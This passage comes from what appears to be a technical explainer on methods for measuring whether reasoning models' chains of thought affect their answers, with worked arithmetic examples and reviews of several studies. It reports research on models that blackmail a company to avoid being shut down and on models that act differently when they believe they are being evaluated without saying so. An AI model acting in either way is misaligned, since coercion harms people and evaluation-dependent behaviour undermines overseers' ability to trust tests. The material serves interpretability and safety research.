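2. Cut the trace just before S, and have the model write from there 100 times. Each run begins with a new sentence, T.
3. Discard the runs in which T means much the same as S.
4. Compare the final answers of the remaining runs with those from the first step.

Without the third step, S would often look unimportant just because the model had written it again. The researchers compare meanings by converting each sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding. They then measure how closely the embeddings of S and T align, using cosine similarity, and count T as different if the result is below the median for their dataset.

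The score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of answers:

importance(S) = Σ p′(a) × log(p′(a) / p(a))

The sum runs over the possible answers a. The probability of an answer is p(a) when S is present and p′(a) when a different sentence replaces S. The score is zero if the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

Suppose S is "3 × 12 = 36" and the model answers 31 in 90 of the 100 runs that contain it. Of the 100 runs with a new sentence, 50 begin with one that differs in meaning, and 39 of those end in 31. That is 78%. Counting all wrong answers together, the importance is

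0.78 × log(0.78 / 0.90) + 0.22 × log(0.22 / 0.10) ≈ 0.06

This score doesn't show which answer became more likely, so an experimenter should report the probabilities too. It becomes infinite if an answer appears only after the replacement, unless the experimenter adds a small amount to every count. Chance also means it is rarely exactly zero. With two possible answers, two sets of 100 runs from the same model would differ by about 0.01 on average.

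Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, using 20 traces from ten mathematics problems. They chose problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time, because its answers to a problem it always solves have little room to change. The most important sentences set out a plan or expressed uncertainty, including changes of direction.

On the same traces, the researchers got a different result when they forced an answer after each sentence, with calculations producing the largest changes. Forcing an answer measures how much closer the latest sentence brings the model to an answer, and calculations account for most of that progress. Resampling shows what would have happened if the model had written something else, and the model would often have done the same calculation a little later.

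A low resampling score, like any small total effect, therefore doesn't show that the model ignores a calculation. As a check, Bogdan and colleagues compared their resampling scores for pairs of sentences with the results of blocking the model's attention to the earlier sentence. The two measures correlated positively in 19 of the 20 traces, but only weakly (0.20 on average).

### When the content comes back

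Discarding replacements that resemble S doesn't stop the model from restoring S's content later. A run might begin with "12 − 5 = 7" and return to "3 × 12 = 36" two sentences later. Macar and colleagues, a group that includes most of the *Thought Anchors* researchers, therefore keep removing the content until the model stops restoring it.

They resample from S and search the new text for the sentence closest in meaning to S. If it is similar enough, they resample again from that sentence, and repeat this until no close match appears or they reach the attempt limit. The resilience of S is the number of times its content comes back. If the model restates the product after the first two removals but not after the third, the resilience is 2.

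If the content returns with the same probability r each time, the average resilience is

r / (1 − r)

A return rate of 50% gives an average resilience of 1, and a rate of 75% gives 3. Resilience measures how persistent the content is, not how much it affects the answer. For example, a model may repeat a pleasantry many times without using it to reach the answer.

Macar and colleagues measure the effect with a stricter importance score they call counterfactual++ importance. It uses the same formula, but p′ comes only from runs in which nothing similar to S appears at the original position or later.

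In the egg example, suppose the product returns in 40 of the 50 runs that began with a different sentence, and 36 of those 40 end in 31. In the other 10 it never returns, and only 3 end in 31. The ordinary score uses all 50 runs and is 0.06. The stricter score uses the 10 without the product:

0.30 × log(0.30 / 0.90) + 0.70 × log(0.70 / 0.10) ≈ 1.03

The sentence now looks about 17 times as important, because the model's own restatements no longer hide its effect.

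Macar and colleagues applied both measures to the blackmail scenario, in which the model learns that a company is about to shut it down. They collected 20 traces that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models. Statements about survival, such as "My primary goal is survival", were the easiest to remove in all four models, with a resilience of about 1 to 4. Their importance on the stricter measure was only 0.001 to 0.003. The researchers conclude that these statements are probably rationalizations and have little effect on the decision.

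### How resampled and foreign insertions compare

The same study tested whether the source of a sentence changes its effect. The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. They wrote the off-policy sentences by hand or took them from another model or from the same model in a different context. For on-policy insertions, they had the model generate many candidates at the chosen point and kept those with the intended meaning.

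They then labelled the model's immediate reaction using a short window of text around the insertion. "No effect" means the model carried on as if the inserted sentence weren't there. "Acknowledgement" means it mentioned the sentence but kept the same plan, and "plan shift" means it changed its approach. They repeated the comparison on mathematics problems.

| Inserted sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Acknowledged | Plan shift | Mathematics: no effect | Acknowledged | Plan shift |
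|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 26.2% | 64.7% |
| From another model | 26.1% | 9.7% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 25.9% | 49.9% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 10.3% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 28.9% | 48.6% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 12.6% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored resampled sentences less than half as often as off-policy ones. Mostly, it acknowledged them more often, and it changed its plan only slightly more often. The final decisions differed more. Off-policy sentences mostly had almost no effect on blackmail, while some kinds of resampled sentences reduced it by up to 100%. In a second scenario, in which the model might expose someone's misconduct, it ignored 7.1% of resampled sentences and 14.0% to 25.7% of off-policy ones.

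Sentences that the same model had written in other contexts did no better than handwritten ones. Familiar style therefore can't explain the advantage of resampled sentences, which probably comes from how well they fit the preceding text. In one example, the handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" followed a plain statement about a passcode, and the model continued without addressing it. The resampled "However, that's speculative" followed a guess about who might have the passcode, and the model dropped the idea. The resampled sentence is also a more specific objection, so some of its effect may come from its content.

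The pattern reversed in mathematics, where the model ignored 32.3% of resampled sentences but only 9.2% of handwritten ones. Resampled sentences still had the highest average score on the study's 0-to-5 scale of local effect, at 3.84 compared with 3.49 to 3.59 for the others, so which insertions had the most effect depends on the measure. Macar and colleagues suggest that outside corrections depend less on context in mathematics than in decisions about strategy.

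Self-repair is another possible interpretation, since a handwritten interruption may prompt the model to check its work, which the labels would record as an acknowledgement or a plan shift. A strong reaction to an edit is not evidence that the model followed it. The claim that off-policy edits understate the influence of reasoning is therefore well supported for the two decision scenarios but not for mathematics, the subject of most editing tests.

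The inserted sentences also contained no errors for the model to fix, so their lack of effect can't be attributed to the model recovering from a mistake. Testing a false step on-policy, using text the model itself generates, is much harder. If a model writes "3 × 12 = 38" once in 10,000 attempts, an experimenter would need about 10,000 samples to get one example. In practice, resampling is better for testing the effect of another plausible step than the effect of a particular mistake.

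### Selecting on what happened after the intervention

An experimenter can choose among replacements for S without introducing a hidden difference between the runs, because what a language model writes next depends only on the text so far, not on how that text got there. The stricter score has a weakness that the ordinary score doesn't share, because it also selects runs by what they contain later, and that later text may reflect things that also affect the answer. Keeping only traces that ended correctly causes a similar problem before the edit.

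Suppose S has no effect on the answer, and the model is right 80% of the time with or without it. After resampling, 1,000 runs divide as follows:

| | Runs | Product never returns | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads the question correctly | 800 | 80 | 95% |
| Model misreads the question | 200 | 180 | 20% |

Within each group, accuracy is the same whether or not the product returns. The filter keeps 260 runs, of which 76 + 36 = 112 (43%) are right. The stricter score is 0.33 even though the true effect is zero, because the filter mostly keeps runs in which the model misread the question.

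Resampling at each reappearance largely avoids this problem. If the model shows that it read the question correctly before it restates the product, cutting the trace at the restatement preserves the correct reading. The 800 good runs stay in the comparison, accuracy remains at 80%, and the score is close to zero. Macar and colleagues' resilience procedure works this way, but their formula for the stricter score is written as a filter. Some selection also remains if they drop the runs that reach the maximum number of attempts.

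An experimenter can check for the problem by reporting how many runs the filter removed, and whether the retained runs differ from the removed ones in length or in anything the model wrote before the content could return. The experimenter can also apply the same filter to the runs that contain S, keeping only those that don't repeat it later. In the example above, if the model restated the product equally often in both conditions, the filter would lower accuracy to 43% in both and remove the false effect.

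### Removing the words but not the cause

Even when the content seems to be gone, the consideration behind it may still affect the answer. A small experiment at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested this with a model whose behaviour had a known cause. Other researchers had trained the model on documents claiming that evaluators like type hints, which are Python labels for the kind of data a variable holds. The model used type hints in about 70% of answers when told it was being evaluated, and in 12% when told it was in ordinary use.

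The model nearly always mentioned the evaluation in its reasoning when it used the extra type hints. The experimenter resampled traces with such a mention until the mention disappeared, with a limit of 20 attempts. The model still used type hints about half the time, compared with a normal rate of roughly 10%. It used them in only about 25% of answers when told not to reason at all, so the rest of the reasoning may have carried the evaluation's influence without mentioning it, for example by discussing professional coding standards.

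In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams report the same kind of result in two models with similar training. Resampling removed every mention the researchers could detect, but the models still wrote type hints more often in evaluations than in ordinary use. The gap was 7.0 percentage points in one model and 65.3 in the other.

A low importance score therefore applies to the statement, not to the belief or goal it expresses. If removing "My primary goal is survival" doesn't change how often a model chooses blackmail, the sentence probably isn't driving the decision, but a concern for survival could still affect the decision without appearing in the text. Macar and colleagues acknowledge this limit, although they regard their result as some evidence against a hidden concern for survival.

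### The similarity threshold

Both importance scores depend on the cutoff for counting two sentences as different. If the cutoff is too high, reworded versions of S count as replacements and dilute its measured effect. If it is too low, few runs remain, and those may have gone in an unusual direction. The median is a convenient but arbitrary cutoff, and it changes with the dataset.

Embeddings are also poorly suited to arithmetic. "3 × 12 = 36" and "3 × 12 = 38" are almost identical as text, so the filter would probably discard the second, although it is the replacement that matters most. The filter might keep "There are three dozen eggs", which has the same content as the original, because its similarity score could fall below the cutoff. For numerical steps, a program that searches for the value and its common rewordings is more reliable.

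When the filter checks the rest of the trace, longer runs are more likely to contain a false match. If an unrelated sentence has a 5% chance of exceeding the cutoff, the chance of at least one false match is 23% for a run with 5 more sentences and 64% for a run with 20 more. The filter therefore keeps short runs more often than long ones, and short runs may differ in accuracy for other reasons. Reporting the scores at several cutoffs, with a hand-checked sample of matches, would show how much the conclusion depends on the cutoff.

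### The cost of resampling

The traces in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. If new text is about as long as the text it replaces, 100 runs from every sentence take about 30 million tokens per trace. This total would double if the runs that follow one sentence didn't also serve as the runs that replace the next. Macar and colleagues name the compute required as the method's main limitation, and repeated removal requires even more.

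Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, used 1.77 billion tokens to analyse 100 multiple-choice questions with two small models, sampling 200 continuations for each option at each point. They confirmed that random error falls with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many. If a model gives an answer half the time, the standard error of that estimated rate is 5 percentage points with 100 samples and 2.5 with 400.

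The probabilities change slowly over most of a trace, with a few sharp jumps. Bigelow and colleagues therefore combine results from neighbouring positions between the jumps, which lets them locate the jumps just as accurately with about a quarter of the samples. But at the largest jumps, where an experimenter most needs precision, their method did slightly worse than the raw data, and sampling only every 16 tokens largely missed the jumps.

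Another way to save compute is to generate many traces and resample only once from each sentence. Macar and colleagues did this to study how Qwen3-8B decides whether to interview a job candidate, using 500 traces for each version of a résumé. They then grouped similar sentences and averaged their effects. Sentences noting that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the rate of "yes" answers by 1 to 8 percentage points, depending on the résumé. This method measures the average effect of a type of sentence, but not that of a particular sentence in a particular trace.

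Limiting the length of each run also saves tokens, but it can create false results. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) cut traces at many points and gave two small models 1,024 tokens to finish reasoning from each point. Success rates sometimes jumped partway through a trace, as if it contained an important insight there. When Bulut raised the limit to 4,096 tokens, one model could solve the same problems from only the first 16 tokens of the trace. The jump had marked the point where the remaining work fit within the original limit.

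To correct for this, Bulut compares a continued trace with a fresh attempt that has the same total number of tokens:

advantage = success rate after continuing − success rate after restarting

Only one of 178 combinations of problem and model met the study's criteria for a partial trace whose value a fresh attempt couldn't match.

### Steps the model almost never omits

Some content returns nearly every time it is removed. If the model restates "3 × 12 = 36" in 99% of runs, only about one run in 100 will lack it, which is too few for a reliable score. Removing the product each time it reappears would take about 100 attempts on average, and the resulting text may be too odd for a fair comparison.

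If the model restores a removed step before answering, the step's ordinary importance score will be close to zero. But the model may restore the step because it can't reach the answer without it. An experimenter who finds high resilience and low ordinary importance should therefore report that the step's effect is unknown. Measuring that effect requires controlling the later text as well.

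## Limiting the model's chance to repair the edit

An experimenter who controls the text after an edit can stop the model from writing the missing content again, but the resulting trace may be one the model would never have produced.

### Setting the later text

In a consistent edit, the experimenter changes a step, recalculates every later value that depends on it, and immediately asks for the answer. In the egg example, the trace becomes "3 × 12 = 38; 38 − 5 = 33", followed by a cue such as "The answer is". The experimenter then compares the probability the model assigns to 33 after the edited trace and after the original trace, using the same cue for both.

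The difference is a fixed-trace effect, because the experimenter has set both the edited step and everything after it. If the model would return to 36 in 80% of its own continuations, those corrections lower the total effect but not the fixed-trace effect.

The last line of the edited trace already contains 33, so the model may simply copy it. Mixing the original and edited versions of each line shows how much this matters. Suppose the results are as follows:

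| Multiplication | Subtraction | Probability of 33 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 12 = 36 | 36 − 5 = 31 | 1% |
| 3 × 12 = 38 | 36 − 5 = 31 | 2% |
| 3 × 12 = 36 | 38 − 5 = 33 | 80% |
| 3 × 12 = 38 | 38 − 5 = 33 | 90% |

Changing both lines raises the probability of 33 by 89 percentage points, but changing the subtraction alone raises it by 79, so most of the effect comes from the last line. To test the multiplication, the experimenter can end the trace at "3 × 12 = 38" and ask for the answer, so that the model has to subtract internally. If 33 then becomes much more likely, the model used the 38.

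Consistent edits are harder to make in the long traces of reasoning models, which may check the same product several times. The experimenter has to delete each check or falsify it too, for example by writing "12 + 12 + 12 = 38". Deleting checks can make the model less inclined to check its later work, and falsifying them makes the text stranger. Suppose a model writes "3 × 12 = 38" once in 10,000 attempts and continues without correcting it one time in five. It would produce the edited trace once in 50,000 attempts. The fixed-trace effect describes what the model does in that rare situation, so it helps to establish what the answer can depend on, but not how often errors reach the answer in ordinary use.

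Even a consistent edited trace still conflicts with the question, which mentions 3 boxes of 12. The model can use the question to correct the error in its answer without writing out the correction. Adding text that supports the error makes some models less likely to correct it. When Xiong and colleagues altered the conclusions of traces on GPQA and forced an immediate answer, the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model followed the altered conclusion in 40% of cases when it was a bare assertion and 63% when it came with a plausible argument. The argument had the opposite effect on the 7-billion-parameter version, lowering the rate from 77% to 39%.

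### Testing a step in intact and damaged contexts

A consistent edit changes a whole stretch of text. To score one step at a time, Zhao and colleagues use the two-part test they applied to self-checks, first with the earlier steps intact and then with them damaged.

Let y\* be the answer the model gives after its full trace. The experimenter keeps the question, the earlier steps and the step under test, deletes everything later, adds "The final result is", and records the probability of y\*. Write S₁(c) for this probability when the step is intact and S₀(c) when the experimenter has made small random changes to its numbers. The value c = 1 means the earlier steps are intact, and c = 0 means the experimenter has changed their numbers too. Then

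necessity = S₁(1) − S₀(1)

sufficiency = S₁(0) − S₀(0)

True-Thinking Score = ½ (|necessity| + |sufficiency|)

Necessity measures how much worse the answer gets when only this step is wrong. Sufficiency measures how far a correct step can bring the model back to y\* when the earlier steps are wrong. The score uses absolute values to measure the size of a step's influence regardless of direction, because a step can also push the model away from y\*.

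The second term is meant to handle redundancy. In a forum post about the work, Zhao, Sun and colleagues distinguish "and" steps, which are all needed for the answer, from "or" steps, any one of which is enough. If a test alters only one "or" step at a time, none of them will appear to matter.

Suppose the egg trace works out the product twice, as "3 × 12 = 36" and then "12 + 12 + 12 = 36". The experimenter asks for the answer after the addition, and the model gives 31 with these probabilities:

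| | Addition intact | Addition altered |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication intact | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Multiplication altered | 0.93 | 0.25 |

Altering only the multiplication causes a drop of 0.02, and altering only the addition causes a drop of 0.01, so each looks unnecessary. Altering both causes a drop of 0.70. The addition's necessity is 0.95 − 0.94 = 0.01, and its sufficiency is 0.93 − 0.25 = 0.68. Its score is the average of the two, ½ (0.01 + 0.68) = 0.345, which correctly indicates that the model can use the addition.

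The multiplication gets a different score even though it does the same job. Only earlier steps count as context, so the multiplication has none, and the experimenter asks for the answer before the addition appears. If the probability of 31 is 0.92 after "3 × 12 = 36" and 0.30 after "3 × 12 = 38", necessity and sufficiency are both 0.62, and so is the score, which is their average. Reporting the two separately is safer than ranking steps by the average.

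The score accounts for redundancy within the trace but not redundancy between the trace and the question. If the model can get 36 from "3 boxes of 12" in the question, the probability of 31 might be 0.92 even with both steps altered. The addition's score would then be ½ (0.01 + 0.01) = 0.01, and the model might have either ignored both lines or read and silently repaired them.

Scores can also be low for the opposite reason, that the model has almost no chance of producing y\* whether the latest step is right or wrong. This may happen early in a long solution if the model has to answer at once. An indispensable opening step can therefore score close to zero, which may partly explain why Zhao and colleagues found higher scores, on average, for later steps. Later steps are also more likely to state the answer, which the model can copy.

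These limits affect how to interpret the study's main finding, that traces contain many "decorative" steps, defined as those scoring 0.005 or less. On the MATH problems, nearly 60% of steps were decorative for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. On the harder AIME problems, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model had an average score of about 0.03, and only 6.4% of its steps scored above 0.3. Models may solve some of the MATH problems from the question alone, and on AIME many early steps may come too soon to affect a forced answer. The percentages are better read as the share of steps with no detectable effect on an answer forced at that point, since the model may still have used some of those steps.

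Zhao and colleagues have better evidence that the score ranks steps usefully. They deleted steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces and had the model answer from what was left. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of the model's accuracy, while deleting high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. The model evidently didn't need the low-scoring steps, although it may have used some of them when they were there.

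The researchers also tried to make models use altered steps that had not changed their answers. They subtracted the average hidden state of low-scoring steps from that of high-scoring ones and added the difference to the hidden states of an altered step. On AMC, another set of competition problems, this turned 55% of one model's right answers into wrong ones, compared with 4% for a random vector of the same size. This is consistent with the model having disregarded the altered step. But the 55% comes from the best layer they tried, and they counted any wrong answer, not just the one the altered number implied, so general disruption may have caused some of the new errors.

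### When later steps can adapt to the edit

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use similar terms for a different measurement. They adapt the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation:

PNS = P(right answer with the original trace and wrong answer with the altered trace)

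This is a joint probability about what would happen in both conditions, and success rates measured separately do not usually determine it. If the model is right with probability p after the original trace and p′ after the altered one, then

p − p′ ≤ PNS ≤ the smaller of p and 1 − p′

With p = 0.9 and p′ = 0.8, the PNS could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.2. If the original trace always leads to the right answer, p is 1 and both limits equal 1 − p′. Yu and colleagues therefore use only traces that reach the right answer and treat p as 1 for those traces.

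To estimate p′, a model writes new continuations after a step is replaced, and another model rates each one for coherence, logic and correctness. The estimated PNS is 1 minus the average rating. If eight of ten continuations in the egg example get full marks and two get none, the PNS of the multiplication is 0.2.

This is a total effect because the later steps can adapt to the edit. The 0.2 could mean that the model rarely needed the product or usually recalculated it. Yu and colleagues require the new text to differ in meaning from the original, which should make restoration less common, as repeated resampling does. In one version of the method, a different model writes the continuations, so any repair reveals little about the model that wrote the trace.

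The papers also use "sufficiency" differently. Zhao and colleagues use it to describe one correct step among damaged ones, while Yu and colleagues use it to describe whether the whole trace leads to the right answer. Two redundant steps can both have a low PNS, because the model can write one when the other is removed.

The method suits its intended purpose of shortening traces. A step that the model can easily replace is a good candidate for removal, even if the model used it the first time. On GSM8K, one version cut the average trace from 8.1 steps to 2.0, and accuracy rose from 90% to 97%.

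### Reading probabilities instead of final answers

Silent repair may restore the right answer but leave it with a lower probability than before the edit. Probability scores such as those of Resck and colleagues can detect this drop.

*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* uses logits, the raw scores behind those probabilities. Its measure begins with the margin between the correct answer's logit and the highest logit of any other token:

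margin = (logit of the correct answer − highest other logit) / S

S is the typical spread of the model's logits, which the researchers estimate once from unedited traces. They then calculate the percentage of the margin that the edit removes:

normalized logit difference decay = 100 × (margin before − margin after) / |margin before|

Suppose that after the original egg trace, the logit of 31 is 20 and the logit of the next most likely answer, 33, is 14. After the edit, they are 17 and 15. The margin falls from 6 to 2 before division by S, so the measure is 100 × (6 − 2) / 6 ≈ 67. The model still answers 31, and if 31 and 33 were the only options, the probability of 31 would have fallen only from 99.8% to 88%.

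A value of 100 means that the edit made the model favour the correct answer and its rival equally, and a higher value means that the model now favours the rival. A negative value means that the edit made the model favour the correct answer more strongly. The researchers include S to compare models with different logit scales, but it cancels out because it appears in both margins. Dividing by the original margin makes the scales comparable.

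The researchers corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and measured the margin at the answer. On GSM8K, the average decay was 97 for Llama 3.1 8B, 96 for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and 61 for Gemma 2 9B. On PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented categories, it was 21 for Llama, 84 for DeepSeek-Coder and −52 for Gemma, although all three models got at least 99% of the puzzles right. The researchers call Gemma's negative result "anti-faithful" and suggest that its written reasoning interferes with an answer it has already computed.

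That explanation is possible, but the measurement compares a complete original trace with an edited one that has a false step and no later steps. A large decay may therefore be due to the missing text rather than the error, and Gemma's margin may have grown because the trace was shorter. Cutting the original trace at the same point, with the step still correct, would separate the effect of the error from that of the missing text. The researchers acknowledge a related problem, that a small decay could mean the earlier steps were already enough.

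They also report that the influence of steps peaks 70% to 85% of the way through a trace and then declines. The peaks in their table range more widely, from step 5 of 8 (63%) to step 16 of 16 (100%), so the table doesn't support a general rule about where to cut a trace.

On GSM8K, the researchers compared only the first token of the answer. If a model splits numbers into digits, this measure can't distinguish 31 from 33, because both start with "3". Adding up the log probabilities of all the tokens in each answer avoids this problem.

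If the answer stays the same but the margin falls much further than after a placebo edit, the edited step probably affected the model. But the fall doesn't show that the model detected and fixed an error, because conflicting text might reduce its confidence in an answer it worked out from the question.

### Scoring consistency as well as change

An experimenter can also let the model repair the edit, rather than prevent it, and score whether the text accounts for the repair. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) does this with 7,186 problems in seven areas, including mathematics, code, law and the review of scientific papers. OpenAI's o3 wrote a flawed argument for a wrong answer to each problem. The researchers placed the argument at the start of a model's thinking, let the model continue, and compared the output with the model's output without the argument.

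They use "stance" for the answer that a piece of text supports, and o3 identified the stance of each part of the output. An output is consistent if the stance stays the same from one part to the next, or if the later part points out a specific flaw in the earlier one. The inserted argument has influence if it changes the stance of the model's own thinking or of its final answer. The researchers write χ for consistency and κ for influence, each equal to 1 or 0. With o for the ordinary output and o′ for the output after the insertion, a model counts as faithful on a problem if

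χ(o) = 1, χ(o′) = 1 and κ(o, o′) = 1

They include only problems on which the inserted argument disagrees with the model's ordinary thinking.

Twelve open models met all three conditions in 50.3% of cases. Qwen3-32B had the highest rate, 73.3%, and Magistral-Small the lowest, 26.1%. The average rate was 24% for code, 28% for mathematics and 70% for legal questions. The quality of the inserted arguments may explain some of the difference. Two people reviewed the same ten arguments from each area, and their judgments approved the arguments as suitably misleading 65% of the time for code, 75% for mathematics and 100% for law.

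The definition has a surprising consequence for open correction. Suppose the model normally reaches 31 in both its thinking and its answer, and the inserted argument supports 33. The formula gives these results:

| What the model does after the insertion | Consistent | Influence | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the argument and answers 33 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Points out the flaw in its thinking and answers 31 | Yes | No | No |
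| Returns to 31 in its thinking without comment | No | No | No |
| Reaches 33 in its thinking, then answers 31 without comment | No | Yes | No |
| Reaches 33 in its thinking, then explains the flaw and answers 31 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A model that immediately rejects the inserted argument and explains why scores 0, because its thinking and answer match what it would have produced without the insertion. If it makes the same correction after its thinking ends, it scores 1. Han and colleagues present an example of open self-correction as faithful, but their formula counts it as faithful only if the model would have taken a different stance without the insertion.

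Any output that fails only the influence condition must be an open correction. Without influence, the model's thinking keeps its earlier stance, which the inserted argument opposed. Since the output is still consistent, the model must have identified a flaw in that argument.

This could considerably change how models rank. Han and colleagues attribute 75% of Magistral-Small's failures to a lack of influence. If those outputs met the other conditions, they were all open corrections, and counting them as faithful would raise the model's rate from 26% to about 81%. The same adjustment would raise Qwen3-32B's rate only from 73% to about 84%.

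It also complicates the study's conclusion that reinforcement learning, which rewards models for correct answers, can reduce faithfulness. Adding reinforcement learning after ordinary fine-tuning lowered the rate from 60% to 46% in MiMo-7B and from 61% to 51% in Olmo-3-7B. But a lack of influence accounted for 69% of the failures in the MiMo model with both kinds of training. Reinforcement learning may have made this model better at rejecting bad arguments.

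The consistency results are more informative about silent recovery. When the gpt-oss models broke consistency, they usually did so at the start of their own thinking, by abandoning the inserted argument without identifying a flaw. The 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model usually broke it between its thinking and its explanation, which resembles the late recoveries that Phan and colleagues found on GSM8K. Reporting the table's categories separately would preserve this information and avoid penalizing open correction.

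### Redirecting the reasoning

A model may respond to a false calculation by redoing it. Xiong and colleagues avoid this by inserting steps that change the terms of a multiple-choice question. One kind of edit restates the options with their labels shifted, so that the text of option B appears under A, the text of C under B, and so on. If the egg question lists 31 as option B, a model that accepts the new labels should answer A.

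The experimenter knows in advance which answer the edit implies. Because the edit relabels every option, the model can't easily finish its reasoning without either using the new labels or returning to the old ones. If ans(T) is the original answer and φ converts each answer to its new label, the scoring rule requires ans(T) when the model openly corrects the edit and φ(ans(T)) otherwise.

Another kind of edit inserts a step that changes the wording of the model's chosen option so that it is no longer correct. A model that follows this edit should choose a different option, but the edit doesn't imply which one. Shifting the labels is therefore the stricter test, because here an unrelated change of answer can also pass.

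The researchers inserted each kind of edit near the beginning, middle or end of the thinking, using two wordings. The ordinary wording was "Let me check the options again", and the correction wording began "Wait, a reliable external correction has just come in". On GPQA, QwQ-32B responded to shifted labels as the scoring rule requires in 40% of cases with the ordinary wording and 69% with the correction wording. On MMLU questions about global facts, the rates were 41% and 79%.

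Xiong and colleagues suggest that a change of direction makes the model re-examine its reasoning. But the second wording also includes a claim that the new labels come from a reliable source, and the model may accept them for that reason instead. Testing a version with "Wait" but no mention of a source would show which matters more.

These edits discourage recalculation but don't prevent repair, because the original options remain in the question. In one example, QwQ-32B went back to the original labels without mentioning the inserted ones. The scoring rule counts this as unfaithful, although the model may have detected the contradiction and relied on the question. The method also works only with multiple-choice questions, and it tests whether the model uses a restatement of the options rather than an intermediate calculation.

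### Measures that need no false text

If the experimenter inserts no error, the model has nothing to repair. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, measure how much the answer depends on the question and on the trace without changing the wording of either. One measure is how uncertain another model is about the answer after reading only the trace. Another is how far the answer probabilities move when the answer's attention to either the question or the trace is blocked. A gradient measure uses the answer's sensitivity to tiny changes in each token's internal representation, and gives the share of that sensitivity that comes from the trace.

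The researchers checked these measures on GPQA questions where a hint had changed the model's answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89% of its traces, and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model did so in 54%. Qwen also scored as more faithful on the uncertainty and gradient measures, but blocking attention to the trace gave the opposite ranking. Comparing two models is weak validation, because a measure unrelated to faithfulness would have an even chance of ranking them correctly.

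Methods that avoid false text also have drawbacks. Sensitivity to a tiny internal change may not predict the effect of changing 36 to 38, and blocking attention puts the model in a state that never occurs in ordinary use. These methods are most useful as a check on an editing test, since self-repair can't explain their results.

### Comparing the designs

The designs differ mainly in who writes the text after the edit and in how they treat a correction.

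| Design | Text after the edit | What it estimates | Opportunity for repair | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent edit | The experimenter sets it, then forces an answer | Fixed-trace effect of a stretch of text | Silent only | The trace may be very unlikely, and the model may copy its last line |
| True-Thinking Score | None, because the model must answer at once | Effect of a step with earlier steps intact and damaged | Silent only | Essential early steps can score close to zero |
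| Probability of necessity and sufficiency | A model writes it | Total effect of replacing a step | Written and silent | A low value can mean either little reliance or frequent repair |
| Logit margin | None, because the model must answer at once | Change in the model's preference for the correct answer | Silent only | Deleting later steps can look like an effect of the error |
| RFEval | The tested model writes it | Whether an inserted argument changes a consistent output | Written and silent | Immediate open correction usually counts as unfaithful |
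| Shifted option labels | The tested model writes it | Whether the model adopts the change or openly rejects it | Written and silent | It works only with multiple-choice questions |
| Information-flow measures | No edit | Dependence of the answer on the trace and the question | None needed | Researchers have done little to validate them |

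## A complete test worked through with numbers

The following data are invented. A model answers 1,500 arithmetic word problems with a written trace and gets 1,250 right. In each correct trace, the experimenter changes the result of one calculation by 1 to 3, then carries the error through the original steps. The experimenter drops the 250 traces in which the final answer would stay the same. That leaves 1,000 edited traces, each from a different problem.

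The experimenter deletes everything after each edit and has the model continue once. The model keeps the correct answer in 620 cases and gives a different one in 380. As a control, the model also continues once from each unedited trace, cut at the same point. Its answer changes in 40 cases, or 4%.

### The naive reading

The 62% is the share of traces in which the answer stayed the same after the experimenter changed one step. It doesn't measure how much of its reasoning the model ignored. An unchanged answer also doesn't show that the model ignored the edit, because the 620 may include traces in which the model openly corrected it. Yee and colleagues observed that researchers generally took any recovery as a sign of unfaithfulness.

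### Separating the edit from the noise

Subtracting the control rate from the observed rate gives

38% − 4% = 34%

so about 340 of the changed answers are attributable to the edit and 40 to noise. This assumes that the edited traces would have changed their answers in 4% of cases without the error. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) states a similar assumption openly. It judges 15 single runs by the noise in its baseline runs, on the condition that the changes under test don't alter that noise.

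Editing a trace may well change how often the answer varies, even if the edit adds no error. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026), perturbing the inputs caused more variation than rerunning them unchanged. If placebo edits changed 7% of answers in the invented test, only about 310 changes would be due to the error.

The 340 is also a difference between two rates, not a list of particular traces. Biologists have the same problem when some animals in a treated group would have died anyway. *Biocontrol of invasive pheretimoid earthworms using Beauveria bassiana*, a study of a fungus that kills earthworms, corrects for this with Abbott's formula. Here the formula gives

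(0.38 − 0.04) / (1 − 0.04) ≈ 0.354

or 354 traces. The extra 14 are traces that the edit would have changed, but that would have gone wrong without it. The formula assumes that the edit and the noise act independently. The simple subtraction is slightly more cautious, and the difference is too small to matter here.

Subtraction works because the experimenter compares every answer with a fixed reference, the correct answer. It can fail when the experimenter compares one fresh edited run with one fresh unedited run. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, derive the expected rate of disagreement for an outcome with two possible values:

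disagreement = average disagreement between repeated runs + δ²

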